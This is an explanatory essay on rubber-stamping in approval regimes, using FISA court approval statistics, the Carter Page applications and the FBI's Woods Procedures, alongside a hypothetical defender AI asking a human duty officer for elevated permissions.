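# Rubber-stamping in authorization regimes: from the FISA court to AI permission requests

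## What an approval requirement is meant to do

An authorization regime is a set of rules under which one party may act only after another approves its request. In the United States, a police officer generally needs a judge's approval to search a house. An engineer at a large software company may need a colleague's approval to log in to a live server. The requester can also be a program, as when an AI coding tool asks its user for permission to run a command. Critics tend to call approvers rubber stamps when they say yes almost every time, but a high approval rate can mean either that the approver isn't looking or that the requester is careful enough to file only sound requests.

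### One request at three in the morning

Suppose a company runs a defender AI, an AI system that protects computers or infrastructure under limited permissions. It can read the logs of every machine and disconnect machines from the network one at a time. At three in the morning, it detects an intruder who has stolen an employee's password and is moving from server to server faster than the AI can disconnect them. The system messages the duty officer to request administrator rights on a thousand machines for four hours so that it can reset passwords and remove the intruder's software. The officer sees a few lines of evidence and buttons to approve or refuse.

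The defender AI is the requester here, and the duty officer is the approver. The message is an elevation request, in which a person or program asks for wider permissions for a limited time. The company keeps the AI's everyday permissions narrow because an AI with administrator rights on a thousand machines could delete the company's data or lock out its staff if it malfunctioned or the intruder found a way to manipulate it. SC Media, a security trade outlet, advises companies to treat AI agents like interns, with minimal permissions at the start and human approval for every sensitive action. But refusing the request leaves the intruder on the network for longer.

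Companies already require human staff to get approval before using powerful access. In June 2024, Google described a system in which engineers are "eligible" for powerful roles but do not hold them permanently. When engineers need a role, they request temporary membership, which typically lasts less than a day. They must give a business justification, and another authorized person must approve the request. For sufficiently sensitive services, the justification must refer to an ongoing emergency. Microsoft sells a comparable product, Privileged Identity Management, which gives approvers 24 hours to respond before the user has to submit a new request. An unanswered request therefore amounts to a refusal, which is tolerable for an employee planning next week's maintenance but useless to an AI defending a network that an intruder has already entered.

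For something as large as a thousand machines, the company might want dual authorization, a rule that two people must approve an action before it goes ahead. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its glossary entry for *dual authorization* that each of the two must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures, so a second officer who cannot read the logs would not qualify. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two people where safety depends on an immediate response.

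The officer may also run into a barrier, such as when the console shows a warning that the request covers more machines than company policy allows. If the officer types "active intrusion" and continues, that is an override. An override means passing a warning or barrier on one's own decision, usually by giving a reason, without anyone else judging whether the reason is good.

The person who grants approval may be unavailable in an emergency, so many systems offer break-glass access, which users can take without prior approval and which the system logs for later review. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, traces the name to fire alarms and describes a mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely. Hospitals need similar access when an unconscious patient's records are behind a login. The University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure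 Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* lists such a procedure as a required safeguard under federal health-data rules. For its most critical services, however, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency, except when it must regain access after locking itself out.

### Warrants, probable cause and the FISC

Courts have used approval requirements for much longer than software companies have. A warrant is a judge's written permission for a search or seizure. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a judge may issue one only "upon probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and the warrant must describe the place to search and the things to seize. The officer writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a "neutral and detached magistrate" (the Supreme Court's phrase, from 1948) reads it. The magistrate can narrow or deny the request (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley,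 *Unwarranted Warrants?*, 2025).

The affidavit has to show probable cause. In 1878 the Supreme Court defined this as facts that would lead a person of prudence and caution to believe that someone had committed the offense. For a search, the facts must also make it probable that evidence is in the place the officer wants to search. Probable cause requires more than a hunch or a reasonable suspicion, but courts have declined to attach a percentage to it, and the Supreme Court has called it "a fluid concept". The warrant may also cover only what the facts support. If an officer has probable cause to look only for a large stolen television, the warrant cannot extend to small drawers. An approver applying the same rule to the defender AI would ask why it needs a thousand machines when the evidence concerns forty.

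The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) is the US court that rules in secret on foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress created it in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). According to the court's own account, eleven federal district judges serve on it part-time, for at most seven years, and one of them is on duty each week. The requester is always the executive branch, and most cases concern electronic surveillance or physical searches. As with an ordinary warrant, the judge must find probable cause, but the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* section requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using, or about to use, each phone line or other facility the government wants to monitor. Proceedings are ex parte, meaning that the court hears only the requester. Ordinary warrant proceedings are also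 ex parte, for the same reason, because a suspect who knew of the application would change phones or move the evidence.

FISA has its own form of break-glass access, which lets the Attorney General authorize surveillance in an emergency before a judge has approved it. The Attorney General must inform a judge at the time and file an application within seven days. If the judge denies the application, the surveillance must stop and the government may not use what it collected as evidence in any court or agency proceeding. A late refusal therefore still takes away much of what the government gained by acting early. It is harder to see what a late refusal would achieve if a defender AI had already wiped a server.

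Under Section 702 of the act, the court reviews the government's certifications and procedures for collecting the communications of foreigners abroad, rather than ruling on each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the section lapsed on June 12, 2026, but that collection continues under a one-year certification the court approved in March. A company could handle its defender AI in the same way, by approving a rule in advance for when the system may take over machines. There would then be no individual requests for anyone to refuse.

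### Stopping, improving and deterring requests

An approval requirement can stop bad requests, improve requests before the approver grants them, and deter requests that would fail. The duty officer stops the defender AI's request by refusing it. The officer improves it by replying that the evidence covers forty machines and granting rights on those forty for one hour. Deterrence happens before a request is sent. After a few refusals, the engineers who maintain the defender AI might configure it to request rights only on machines that show signs of the intruder, so it would never send the request for a thousand machines.

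A request is recorded as a refusal only if it is stopped. A request that was improved is recorded as an approval, perhaps with a note that someone changed it, and a request that someone was deterred from making is not recorded.

The FISC's procedure allows an application to be improved considerably before there is a final version to deny. Except in emergencies, the government submits a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute, often calls the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out weaknesses. The judge then indicates the likely next step, which may be to approve the application, ask for more facts, hold a hearing, consider conditions, bring in an outside expert, or deny the application in whole or in part. The government can then add information, or rewrite, postpone or withdraw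 the application. A judge can therefore block a surveillance plan without denying a final application. How such cases appear in the statistics depends on when counting starts and which outcomes are counted separately. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* has separate counts for applications submitted and for orders granted, modified and denied.

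Deterrence depends on what the requester believes. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley argue that police officers have little interest in requesting warrants that a judge will refuse or a later court will overturn, so they will tend to file only where they see an argument for probable cause, provided they expect the judge to scrutinize the affidavit. An approver who has stopped reading can therefore keep deterring bad requests until requesters notice, while a careful approver with a reputation for laxity deters very little. Deterrence can also discourage sound requests, since a requester who expects a long argument may go without permissions it needs. Neither this harm nor the benefit of deterring bad requests is visible.

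### Telling a rubber stamp from a careful approver

A rubber stamp is an approver whose decision does not depend on the merits of the request. Being quick or agreeable does not by itself make an approver a rubber stamp. An officer who approves everything unread is a rubber stamp, and so is one who refuses everything unread or approves whatever arrives before the end of the shift. An officer who approves a hundred sound requests in a row is not a rubber stamp if they would have turned down a bad one, but the log does not show whether they would have.

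The approval rate is the share of all requests that the approver approves. The catch rate is the share of bad requests that the approver refuses or corrects. The false refusal rate is the share of sound requests that the approver refuses. The table gives invented figures for a duty officer who handled 100 elevation requests, ten of which were bad as filed.

| Outcome | Ought to be refused | Sound | All |
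|---|---|---|---|
| Approved as filed | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Corrected, then approved | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Refused | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The officer's approval rate is 95%, which includes the four requests approved after correction. The catch rate is 70% (seven out of ten), and the false refusal rate is about 2% (two out of 90).

A second officer, who reads nothing and refuses every twentieth request, also approves 95% of requests, but on average refuses 5% of the bad ones and 5% of the sound ones. A rubber stamp would tend to refuse both at the same rate, since it ignores the merits. The gap between the first officer's refusal rates, 70% and 2%, counts in that officer's favor, but nobody can work out that gap from the approval rate.

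A little algebra shows how bad the problem can get. Leave corrections aside, and let *b* be the share of requests that ought to be refused, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false refusal rate. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

If 30% of requests are bad, a perfect approver (*c* = 1, *f* = 0) approves 70% of all requests and an approver who signs everything approves 100%, so they are easy to tell apart. If 1% are bad, the rates are 99% and 100%. The approval rate is therefore informative only to someone with a decent estimate of *b*, the share of requests that are bad, and deterrence lowers *b*. Requesters file mainly what they expect the approver to approve, and this selection effect means the requests on record are not a fair sample of what they might have wanted to do.

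Catch rates are harder to measure than approval rates, because someone has to establish which requests were bad, independently of the approver's decisions. One way is to plant test requests that are known to be bad and count how many the approver catches. Without a method like this, an organization usually learns about a missed request when it causes damage.

### The stages of a request

An approval can go wrong at several points, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others. A request passes through these stages, though not every request meets a barrier to override:

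1. Selection. The requester decides what to ask for. Others may filter the requests before the approver sees them: an application for FISA surveillance needs the Attorney General's approval before it can go to a judge.
2. Information. The approver learns something about the case, usually from the requester. The duty officer reads the defender AI's summary of the logs, and if the intruder has tampered with the logs, the summary will be wrong in a way that the officer cannot see.
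3. Reading. The approver spends some amount of time and attention on the request. Approval fatigue, the decline in an approver's scrutiny as requests accumulate, does its damage here.
4. Decision. The approver grants, corrects or refuses the request. Under dual authorization a second person then has to decide as well, and may or may not look at the case afresh.
5. Override. Someone passes a warning or a barrier by giving a reason, or takes break-glass access and skips the earlier approval altogether.
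6. Later review. Someone examines afterwards what the requester did with the permission and whether the approver should have granted it.

Later review is the approver's main chance to learn from mistakes, and it gets much more attention in some regimes than in others. Judges who approve search warrants probably don't know whether the search found anything, according to de Figueiredo and colleagues. At Google, a team might review the past week's break-glass events in a regular meeting, where colleagues know the work well enough to notice that someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. But Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that supports them, such audits "can become rubber stamps".

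## What the FISA court's approval figures measure

Between 1979 and 2012, US agencies sent the FISC 33,900 requests, and its judges denied eleven. Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* puts the approval rate at 99.97% and notes that the press, legal scholars and members of Congress almost always took it as evidence that the court was not doing its job. The court's presiding judge objected that such figures cover only signed, final applications. By the time the government signs an application, it usually knows what the judge thinks of it.

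### From proposal to ruling

Suppose the FBI wants to monitor three phones that it believes a foreign spy is using. The Justice Department sends the court a nearly final draft, called a proposed application or "read copy", that still lacks the signatures of the senior officials who must approve it. Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, described the court's review of such drafts in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A staff attorney might ask how the FBI knows that the suspect uses the third phone. In the analysis, the attorney may recommend that the judge demand more facts, require the government to report back on the surveillance, or authorize it for a shorter time.

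If the judge tells the government that the evidence about the third phone looks thin, the department can add facts, drop that phone, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or abandon it. At a hearing, the judge can question the lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. The department then files the signed application and the judge rules on it. The judge can still redraft the order or attach conditions at this point. If the judge is inclined to deny the application, the court must prepare a statement of reasons.

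The Department of Justice (2026) counts only the signed, final applications in its yearly report to Congress. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts those too, but adds proposals that the government abandoned after learning that the court would not grant them. It also records changes to the draft orders that the court brought about before the final filing. The request for three phones could therefore enter the statistics in several ways:

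| What happens to the request | Justice Department's count | Administrative Office's count |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI adds facts about the third phone, and the judge grants the order as drafted | Approved | Granted |
| The government drops the third phone after the judge objects to it | Approved | Denied in part |
| The government shortens the surveillance before the final filing because the judge wants it shorter | Approved | Modified |
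| The judge shortens the surveillance after the final filing | Approved with modification | Modified |
| The government gives up after learning that the judge would refuse | Not counted | Denied in full |
| The FBI never sends the request | Not counted | Not counted |

In the first case, the court made the government find better evidence, but neither office records this as a change. The Administrative Office counts changes to the orders that the government drafts for the judge to sign, not facts the government adds to support them.

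### Walton's 24.4%

In his letter of July 29, 2013, Walton also told the committee that in a typical week the court asked for more information or modified the government's terms in "a significant percentage of cases". The court had only just started to track how often this happened. In a second letter that October, Walton (2013) reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July through September were substantively changed because of the court's questions or actions. The figure includes changes to the information the government provided or to the surveillance the court authorized, but not corrections of typing errors.

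The figures for final applications in the same year look very different. *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"* (Lin, 2015) cites 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in 2013, of which the court denied none and modified 34, or about 2%.

Walton cautioned that the 24.4% was an attempt to measure the results of informal conversations, so it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The figure was also the court's own, measured over three months when critics were calling the court a rubber stamp. Walton believed those months were typical and promised to tell Congress if later data suggested otherwise.

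Commentators have drawn conclusions that this number can't support. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, wrote in *The Data on FISA Warrants* (2013) that the court "bounces a quarter" of the government's applications. But an application counts toward the 24.4% even if the government just added an important fact after a phone call, and "bounces" is the wrong word for that. Lin pointed out that critics could still see a rubber stamp in the 76% that went through unchanged. But those approvals don't by themselves show rubber-stamping, because a careful judge would also approve a sound application unchanged. To interpret the 76%, we would need to know how many of those applications had something wrong with them.

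The proportion seems to have stayed about the same for some years. Judge James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021, told a conference in March 2026 that the court requires changes to about 20% of applications before approving them, as Swift reported in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (2026). He gave the example of asking how the government knew that the target, and not the target's wife, would be using a computer. He also said that judges don't write opinions when they approve routine requests, so outsiders can rarely check how good the questions were.

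### The 2025 figures, counted both ways

In 2025 the government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. Of these, 250 included electronic surveillance, and the Department of Justice reports that the court approved all 250, modifying eight of them. The department's report also includes the Administrative Office's count of 257 applications for the year.

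| Outcome in 2025 | Justice Department (electronic surveillance) | Administrative Office (surveillance and searches) |
|---|---|---|
| Granted without modification | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | Not listed separately | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 250 | 257 |

The two counts are consistent. Excluding the three full denials, the Administrative Office counted 254 applications, the same number that the government filed in final form. The three were therefore most likely proposals that the government dropped before signing. The court modified eight of the 250 final applications for surveillance. Even if it also modified all four of the applications that sought only physical searches, at least 70 of the 82 modifications must have come before the final filing, so the Justice Department's count does not include them.

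The approval rate for 2025 is 100% on the Justice Department's figures for surveillance. On the Administrative Office's figures, it is 99% if partial denials count as approvals, 93% if only full and modified grants count, and 61% if the judge has to accept the government's draft order unchanged. The two sources differ more sharply on final applications for business records. The government filed three in 2025, and the court approved all three without changes by the Justice Department's count but modified all three by the Administrative Office's.

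The share of applications for surveillance or searches that the court granted without modification also fell, from 74% in 2024 (228 of 307) to 61% in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The reason is unclear. The judges may have become stricter, the applications may have got worse, or the judges may have started attaching one new condition to many orders. The Administrative Office counts a new reporting requirement, a shorter authorization and a change to the list of targeted phones all as modifications, and publishes only the total.

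Mixing the two methods can also suggest a trend that may not exist. The Washington Times (2018) reported a record number of rejections in 2017: 26 applications denied in full and 50 in part, compared with 21 rejections in the previous four decades. But for most of those decades the only published figures covered final applications. Congress did not require the courts to publish their own count until 2015. At least part of the jump therefore came from counting abandoned proposals and partial denials that the older figures left out.

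One refusal from 2025 is public. On January 28, the court turned down an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released a redacted opinion that July. According to ODNI (2025), the request raised novel or significant legal questions, so the court appointed an outside adviser. It then denied the request because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the "facilities or places" the FBI wanted to monitor.

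This seems to conflict with 250 approvals out of 250, but the government probably filed the application the year before. One application for electronic surveillance was still pending at the end of 2024, and the court decided it in 2025. If that was the request for the classified technique, the Justice Department's tally would not include it, because the tally covers applications filed in 2025. This connection is inferred from the dates. The refusal does appear in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which counts orders granting or denying an application, regardless of when the government filed it.

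### Why agencies rarely file losing requests

Clarke argues that the approval rate would be close to 100% even if the judges were careful, because of the selection effect. When two parties to an ordinary lawsuit can both predict the ruling, they can settle and avoid the cost of a trial. An agency that wants to tap a phone has nobody to settle with, so it either applies or goes without the wiretap. If applying is burdensome and the agency knows how the judge will rule, it will apply only when it expects to win.

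The assumption that applications are burdensome is fairly safe. They take up the time of lawyers and intelligence analysts, and the Justice Department has complained that the process diverts scarce experts. Its lawyers also appear before the same judges repeatedly and don't want a reputation for making losing arguments. Lin suspects that refusals would count against them in performance reviews. An April 2024 law probably added to the burden. According to ODNI, the law's changes include a certification that each application is accurate and complete and, for surveillance of Americans, a summary of the investigative techniques already tried.

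It is less obvious that the government knows the standard, because some cases will always be borderline, but Clarke gives two reasons to think it does. After 33,900 requests, the government's lawyers have a good idea of how the court will treat the next one. And when they are unsure, the judge tells them before they file. Without this preview, the lawyers would probably file some applications with, say, an 80% chance of success and lose a fifth of them. Instead, they can improve a doubtful application until it passes or drop it, so almost nothing that reaches a final ruling is in doubt.

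This explanation should apply to other ex parte proceedings, and Clarke finds the same pattern in them. Federal and state agencies made 50,419 requests for wiretaps in criminal investigations between 1968 and 2012, and courts approved 99.93% of them. Courts also approve nearly all requests for delayed-notice warrants, which let investigators search a place and tell the occupant later. They granted 760 of 763 in the year to September 2008.

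Clarke uses these comparisons to argue against the explanation of James Carr, a former FISC judge, who attributed the high approval rate to FISA's low standard of proof. To get a delayed-notice warrant, investigators have to show probable cause and also that the delay is necessary. If the standard determined the approval rate, this extra requirement should lower it, but it doesn't seem to. Clarke's explanation is that requesters adjust to whatever the standard is. For the same reason, Clarke expected that letting an outside advocate argue against the government in a few important cases would leave the approval rate about the same.

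### If the other courts are rubber stamps too

Judges may also be signing wiretap applications unread. Clarke calls this objection credible and answers that the problem would then lie with ex parte proceedings in general. That is a reasonable argument against singling out the FISC, but the comparison is then no longer evidence that anyone reads the applications carefully. A court that signs everything and a court that receives only sound applications would both approve about 99.9% of them. A similar approval rate at a second court, or among judges who approve almost every police search warrant, doesn't help tell the two apart.

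Brenner also argued that the FISC looks tougher than the ordinary courts. The argument rests on a footnote in Walton's July letter, where Walton wrote that ordinary courts declined to authorize only five of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 through 2012. That is an approval rate of 99.96%, which Walton said was higher than the FISC's. But over the longer periods that Clarke uses, the FISC has the higher rate, 99.97% compared with 99.93% for the ordinary courts. These differences are weak evidence of toughness because they are only a few hundredths of a percentage point and change direction with the choice of years.

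The selection argument also leaves open whether the court's standard is high or low, because it requires only that the government know the standard. If the FBI learned that the judges accept thin evidence, it would file applications with thin evidence and win those too. Selection would produce a high approval rate under any predictable judge, so the rate can't prove whether the judges review applications carefully.

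Clarke's figures from outside law enforcement are more useful because the requesters are different. Judges in Connecticut granted 90% of ex parte requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases between July 2009 and July 2013. The US patent office has granted 92% of the 12,874 requests since 1981 to re-examine a patent. Many people who ask for a restraining order have presumably never done so before, and get no preview of the ruling. If their requests fail more often, that fits the idea that a near-perfect record depends on the requester knowing the standard. The support is weak, though, because among other differences, a judge considering a restraining order can hold a hearing with both sides to decide the same question.

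Ordinary wiretaps also face a later check that most FISA surveillance does not. Prosecutors usually want to use wiretap evidence at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it. That gives investigators a reason to prepare a sound application even if the approving judge isn't paying attention. According to ODNI, the government gave notice that it intended to use certain FISA information in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 and two in 2024. The pressure not to file bad FISA requests therefore has to come mostly from the government's own reviewers and from the FISC. As a result, the selection effect could be weaker for FISA requests than for wiretaps, even though the approval rates are similar.

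The government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in 2013 and 250 in 2025, a drop of 84%, while the approval rate for final applications barely changed. Agencies may now expect closer scrutiny and hold back requests. The drop could equally reflect changes in their priorities, their targets' habits or the available technology, all of which ODNI gives as reasons why its statistics fluctuate.

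### What an approval rate can establish

The formula from the previous section makes it possible to say how little the rate depends on the judge. With *b* for the share of bad requests, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false refusal rate, it can be written:

approval rate = 1 − [*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Suppose 1% of requests are bad and judges wrongly refuse 1% of the sound ones. A judge who catches 90% of the bad requests correctly refuses 0.9% of all requests and mistakenly refuses 0.99%, and so approves 98.1%. A judge who catches only 10% of the bad requests approves 98.9%. The second judge lets through nine times as many bad requests, yet the approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. With 257 applications a year, the first judge would refuse about five and the second about three. Chance alone could easily produce that difference from one year to the next.

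An approval rate does limit how many bad applications the judges can have caught. If they refused eleven of 33,900 final applications, they caught at most eleven bad ones at that stage. If even 1% of the final applications had been bad, there would have been 339 bad ones, and the judges would have caught at most about 3% of those. So either bad final applications were much rarer than one in a hundred, or the judges missed almost all of them. Telling which is true requires separate evidence about the applications' quality, such as a check of their contents for errors.

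The court refused only eleven final applications in more than three decades, so it wrongly refused at most eleven sound ones. The government may have abandoned other sound requests earlier, after a discouraging phone call or without contacting the court at all, and the count excludes those.

The Administrative Office's figures also show that the court wasn't simply signing whatever arrived. In 2025 it modified, partly denied or fully denied 100 of 257 applications. Judges are unlikely to have made those changes without reading the applications, because approving them unchanged would have been less work and because Walton describes questions and staff analyses. People outside the process don't know how many of the remaining 157 the court should have changed, so they can't calculate its catch rate.

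### Yearly approvals under Section 702

The 2025 figures for individual applications leave out the yearly certifications for the Section 702 program. Each certification describes the kinds of intelligence the government wants and comes with procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. Walton's letter describes a slower review than for individual orders. The government usually submits its proposal about a month before the final filing, several staff lawyers review it, and the judge writes an opinion. The stakes of each ruling are also much larger. ODNI estimates that the government had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, compared with 606 under orders that required probable cause.

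An approval rate based on so few decisions is almost meaningless. The court issued three rulings on certifications in 2025 and approved two. The refusal, on February 20, concerned a new certification for intelligence on drug trafficking. The court found it generally lawful, but wanted two agencies' procedures to spell out the stricter test that FISA applies to information about Americans. The government amended the procedures, and the court approved them on April 9. A tally would count this as a refusal, although it was closer to a correction that took seven weeks.

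As a second layer of approval, an FBI employee must write a justification and get a supervisor or a lawyer to approve it before searching the program's data for an American's communications. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. ODNI credits technical controls, policy changes and greater caution among staff for keeping the number low. One of the technical controls is that the FBI's systems now search Section 702 data only if the user asks for it, so the approval requirement can't explain the whole drop. Still, an approval rate wouldn't show this kind of drop, because it doesn't count searches that nobody requested.

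The legal basis for all this is now uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the lapse in June automatically repealed Section 702 and the rest of its title. Collection can continue under existing court orders until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms. Reformers have long demanded a warrant requirement. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the program through the annual defense bill.

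If Congress lets the remaining orders expire, the government will generally need an individual order, based on probable cause, for each target it now reaches through the program. The FISC could then receive many applications of a kind less familiar to its judges and the government's lawyers. On Clarke's reasoning, more of these would fail at first, and the approval rate would drop even if the judges were no stricter than before.

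## When the approver knows only what the requester says

In an ex parte proceeding, the requester largely decides which facts the approver sees. A FISC judge has the application, the government's answers to any questions, and little else. From these, the judge can check whether the application covers everything the law requires and whether its statements are consistent. But the judge can't tell whether the statements are true without evidence from outside the application, and omissions are even harder to discover.

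### An invented application

Suppose the FBI wants to monitor an engineer's phone, and its case consists of four statements:

1. The engineer works for a company that makes jet engines.
2. On March 3, the engineer met an officer of a foreign intelligence service in a café.
3. A source with a reliable record says that the engineer offered to sell the officer designs.
4. On March 5, the engineer paid cash for a second phone, which is the one the FBI wants to monitor.

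A judge can check this application for gaps and contradictions. Without statement 4, it would be incomplete because nothing would connect the engineer to the phone. If the FBI added that the engineer had used this phone to arrange the café meeting, the judge would notice that the meeting came two days before the purchase.

Suppose the shop's receipt is dated May 3 and an agent misread it. The judge cannot know this, but anyone who compares statement 4 with the receipt will find the mistake.

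Suppose also that on March 4 the engineer told the company's security office about the meeting, and that the FBI has a note of this, but the application doesn't mention it. Someone who checks each statement against its supporting document won't find the omission, because there is no statement about the security office to check. They would have to read the rest of the case file and recognize that the note matters. If the note were in another agency's files, even reading the whole case file wouldn't reveal the omission.

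Some invented numbers show how much the note could matter. Suppose the judge starts with a 20% chance that the engineer is a spy, or odds of one to four. If a spy is four times as likely as an innocent engineer to have such a meeting, the meeting raises the odds to one to one, or 50%. If an innocent engineer is ten times as likely as a spy to report the meeting, the note lowers the odds to one to ten, or about 9%. A judge who isn't told about the note stays at 50%, however carefully they read.

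The judge could ask whether the engineer reported the meeting, but would have to think of the question, and the answer would come from the FBI. The judge also cannot assume the worst about everything an application leaves out, because every application leaves out most of the case file and the judge would have to refuse them all.

This puts a limit on the catch rate. If a bad application reads exactly like a sound one, the judge has to treat the two alike and will refuse them equally often. Let *h* be the share of bad requests whose defects don't show in the application, *v* the catch rate for defects that do show, and *f* the false refusal rate. Then:

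catch rate = (1 − *h*)*v* + *hf*

If half of the bad requests have hidden defects, a judge who catches 90% of those with visible defects and wrongly refuses 1% of sound requests catches about 45% of all bad requests. Perfect reading would raise this only to about 50%, because even a conscientious judge is no better than a rubber stamp at catching hidden defects.

A duty officer who gets a request from a defender AI has the same problem as a FISC judge. The AI might report a burst of traffic between servers without mentioning that a scheduled backup began at the same minute. But the officer may be able to check the logs, which a judge can't do with the FBI's files.

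### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 the FBI suspected Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign on foreign policy, of acting as an agent of Russia. The FISC approved surveillance of him that October and approved renewals in January, April and June 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported seven significant errors and omissions in the first application. According to *The FBI's FISA Mess* (Orpett and Wittes, 2021), the government failed to correct these in the renewals and added ten more.

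Part of the case against Page came from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer and FBI source. The applications had to describe his reliability to the court. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the applications gave the false impression that prosecutors had considered Steele's past reports reliable enough to use in court, and that the FBI had corroborated more of them than it had. FBI rules required the agents on the Page case to have Steele's handling agent approve this description, but they didn't. The handling agent knew it was wrong, and later told the Inspector General that he would not have approved it.

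The FBI also interviewed Steele's main informant, who contradicted Steele's reports on several critical issues, but it kept relying on the reports in its renewal applications.

According to the Inspector General's 2019 report, the CIA told the FBI two months before the first application that Page had been its approved contact from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The applications also left this out, although they used one of those dealings as evidence against him. Before the last renewal, the FBI supervisor who was going to swear to the application asked whether Page had ever been a source. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email from the CIA to say he had not. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement.

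The government had all of the missing information, in an agent's memory, a set of interview notes or an email, but the applications left it out. A judge who wondered about Steele's reliability would have found a statement about it in the application. Page couldn't object, because he didn't know about the surveillance. FBI supervisors, FBI lawyers and senior Justice Department officials must approve an application before it reaches the court, but they too were relying on what the agents had put together. The court could have refused any of the three renewals, but each time it had the same one-sided account.

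The court approved the initial application and all three renewals. The Justice Department later conceded that two of the renewals had lacked probable cause, so those authorizations were invalid, but a count of approvals would still include them.

The Inspector General found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance of Page. As Orpett and Wittes point out, this left the possibility, in some ways scarier, that the FBI made mistakes like these all the time.

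### The Woods Procedures

The FBI already had a system for keeping errors out of its applications. In November 2000 the FISC raised concerns about errors in 75 counterterrorism applications, and the following April the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures, which are supposed to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes the steps:

1. The agent in charge of the case compiles a "Woods File", which must contain a document supporting every factual statement in the application.
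2. If the application relies on a confidential source, the source's handling agent or another authorized person confirms the description of the source's reliability.
3. The agent searches FBI databases for any criminal investigation of the target and any past relationship between the target and the FBI.
4. The agent signs a form stating that the file supports every statement. A supervisor reviews the file and signs too.
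5. For a renewal, the agent checks the old statements again as well as the new ones.

Following step 2 would have exposed the problem with the description of Steele. The procedures were less suited to revealing Page's history with the CIA, because the searches cover the FBI's own records. The procedures also don't require anyone to ask whether the application is complete. In the invented case, a perfect Woods File would correct the date on the receipt but still leave out the engineer's report to the security office.

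Auditors from the Inspector General's office visited eight FBI field offices to find out whether the Page case was unusual. They picked 29 of the 3,399 applications that the FBI had made between October 2014 and September 2019 for surveillance or searches of U.S. persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents. The FBI couldn't find the original Woods File for four of the 29, and in three of those cases it didn't know whether one had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst.

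The FBI and the Justice Department then checked the 29 applications against all of the FBI's records. They reported 209 errors to the court, spread over 27 applications. They found that another 209 statements had adequate support, but it was missing from the Woods File, which brought the total to 418 instances of non-compliance. The department classed four of the errors as material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision on probable cause.

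| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | The application reported the target's support for an organization, but not that the target was trying to provoke law enforcement |
| Differs from the source document | 93 | The target returned from a country of concern, according to the application, but from another continent according to the file |
| Wrong date | 42 | November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
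| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No support found | 17 | The application traced a source's information to the target's relative, which nothing in the file confirmed |
| Wrong origin given | 15 | The application credited social media for information that came from a human source |
| Total | 209 | |

The supervisor's review is itself an approval step, and some supervisors seem to have been rubber stamps. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General generally found no record of the review except a signature, so the auditors couldn't tell how thorough it had been. But the signature certifies that the supervisor compared the application with the file, and that comparison should have revealed most of the 418 problems. The auditors thought that agents and supervisors who know a case well may believe a statement without confirming it. They recommended that the FBI consider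 having someone independent verify the file.

The FBI also told its field offices to account for the Woods File of every application since January 2015, more than 7,000 in all. At least 183 files were missing or incomplete. In November 2020, the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of its Woods Files. An FBI official told the auditors that a file counted as "accounted for" if the field office had rebuilt it before the deadline. None of the updates to the court gave the number of files that offices had to repair or replace. The court still depended on what the FBI chose to mention, even while overseeing the repair of a process that had misinformed it.

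### Did the errors matter?

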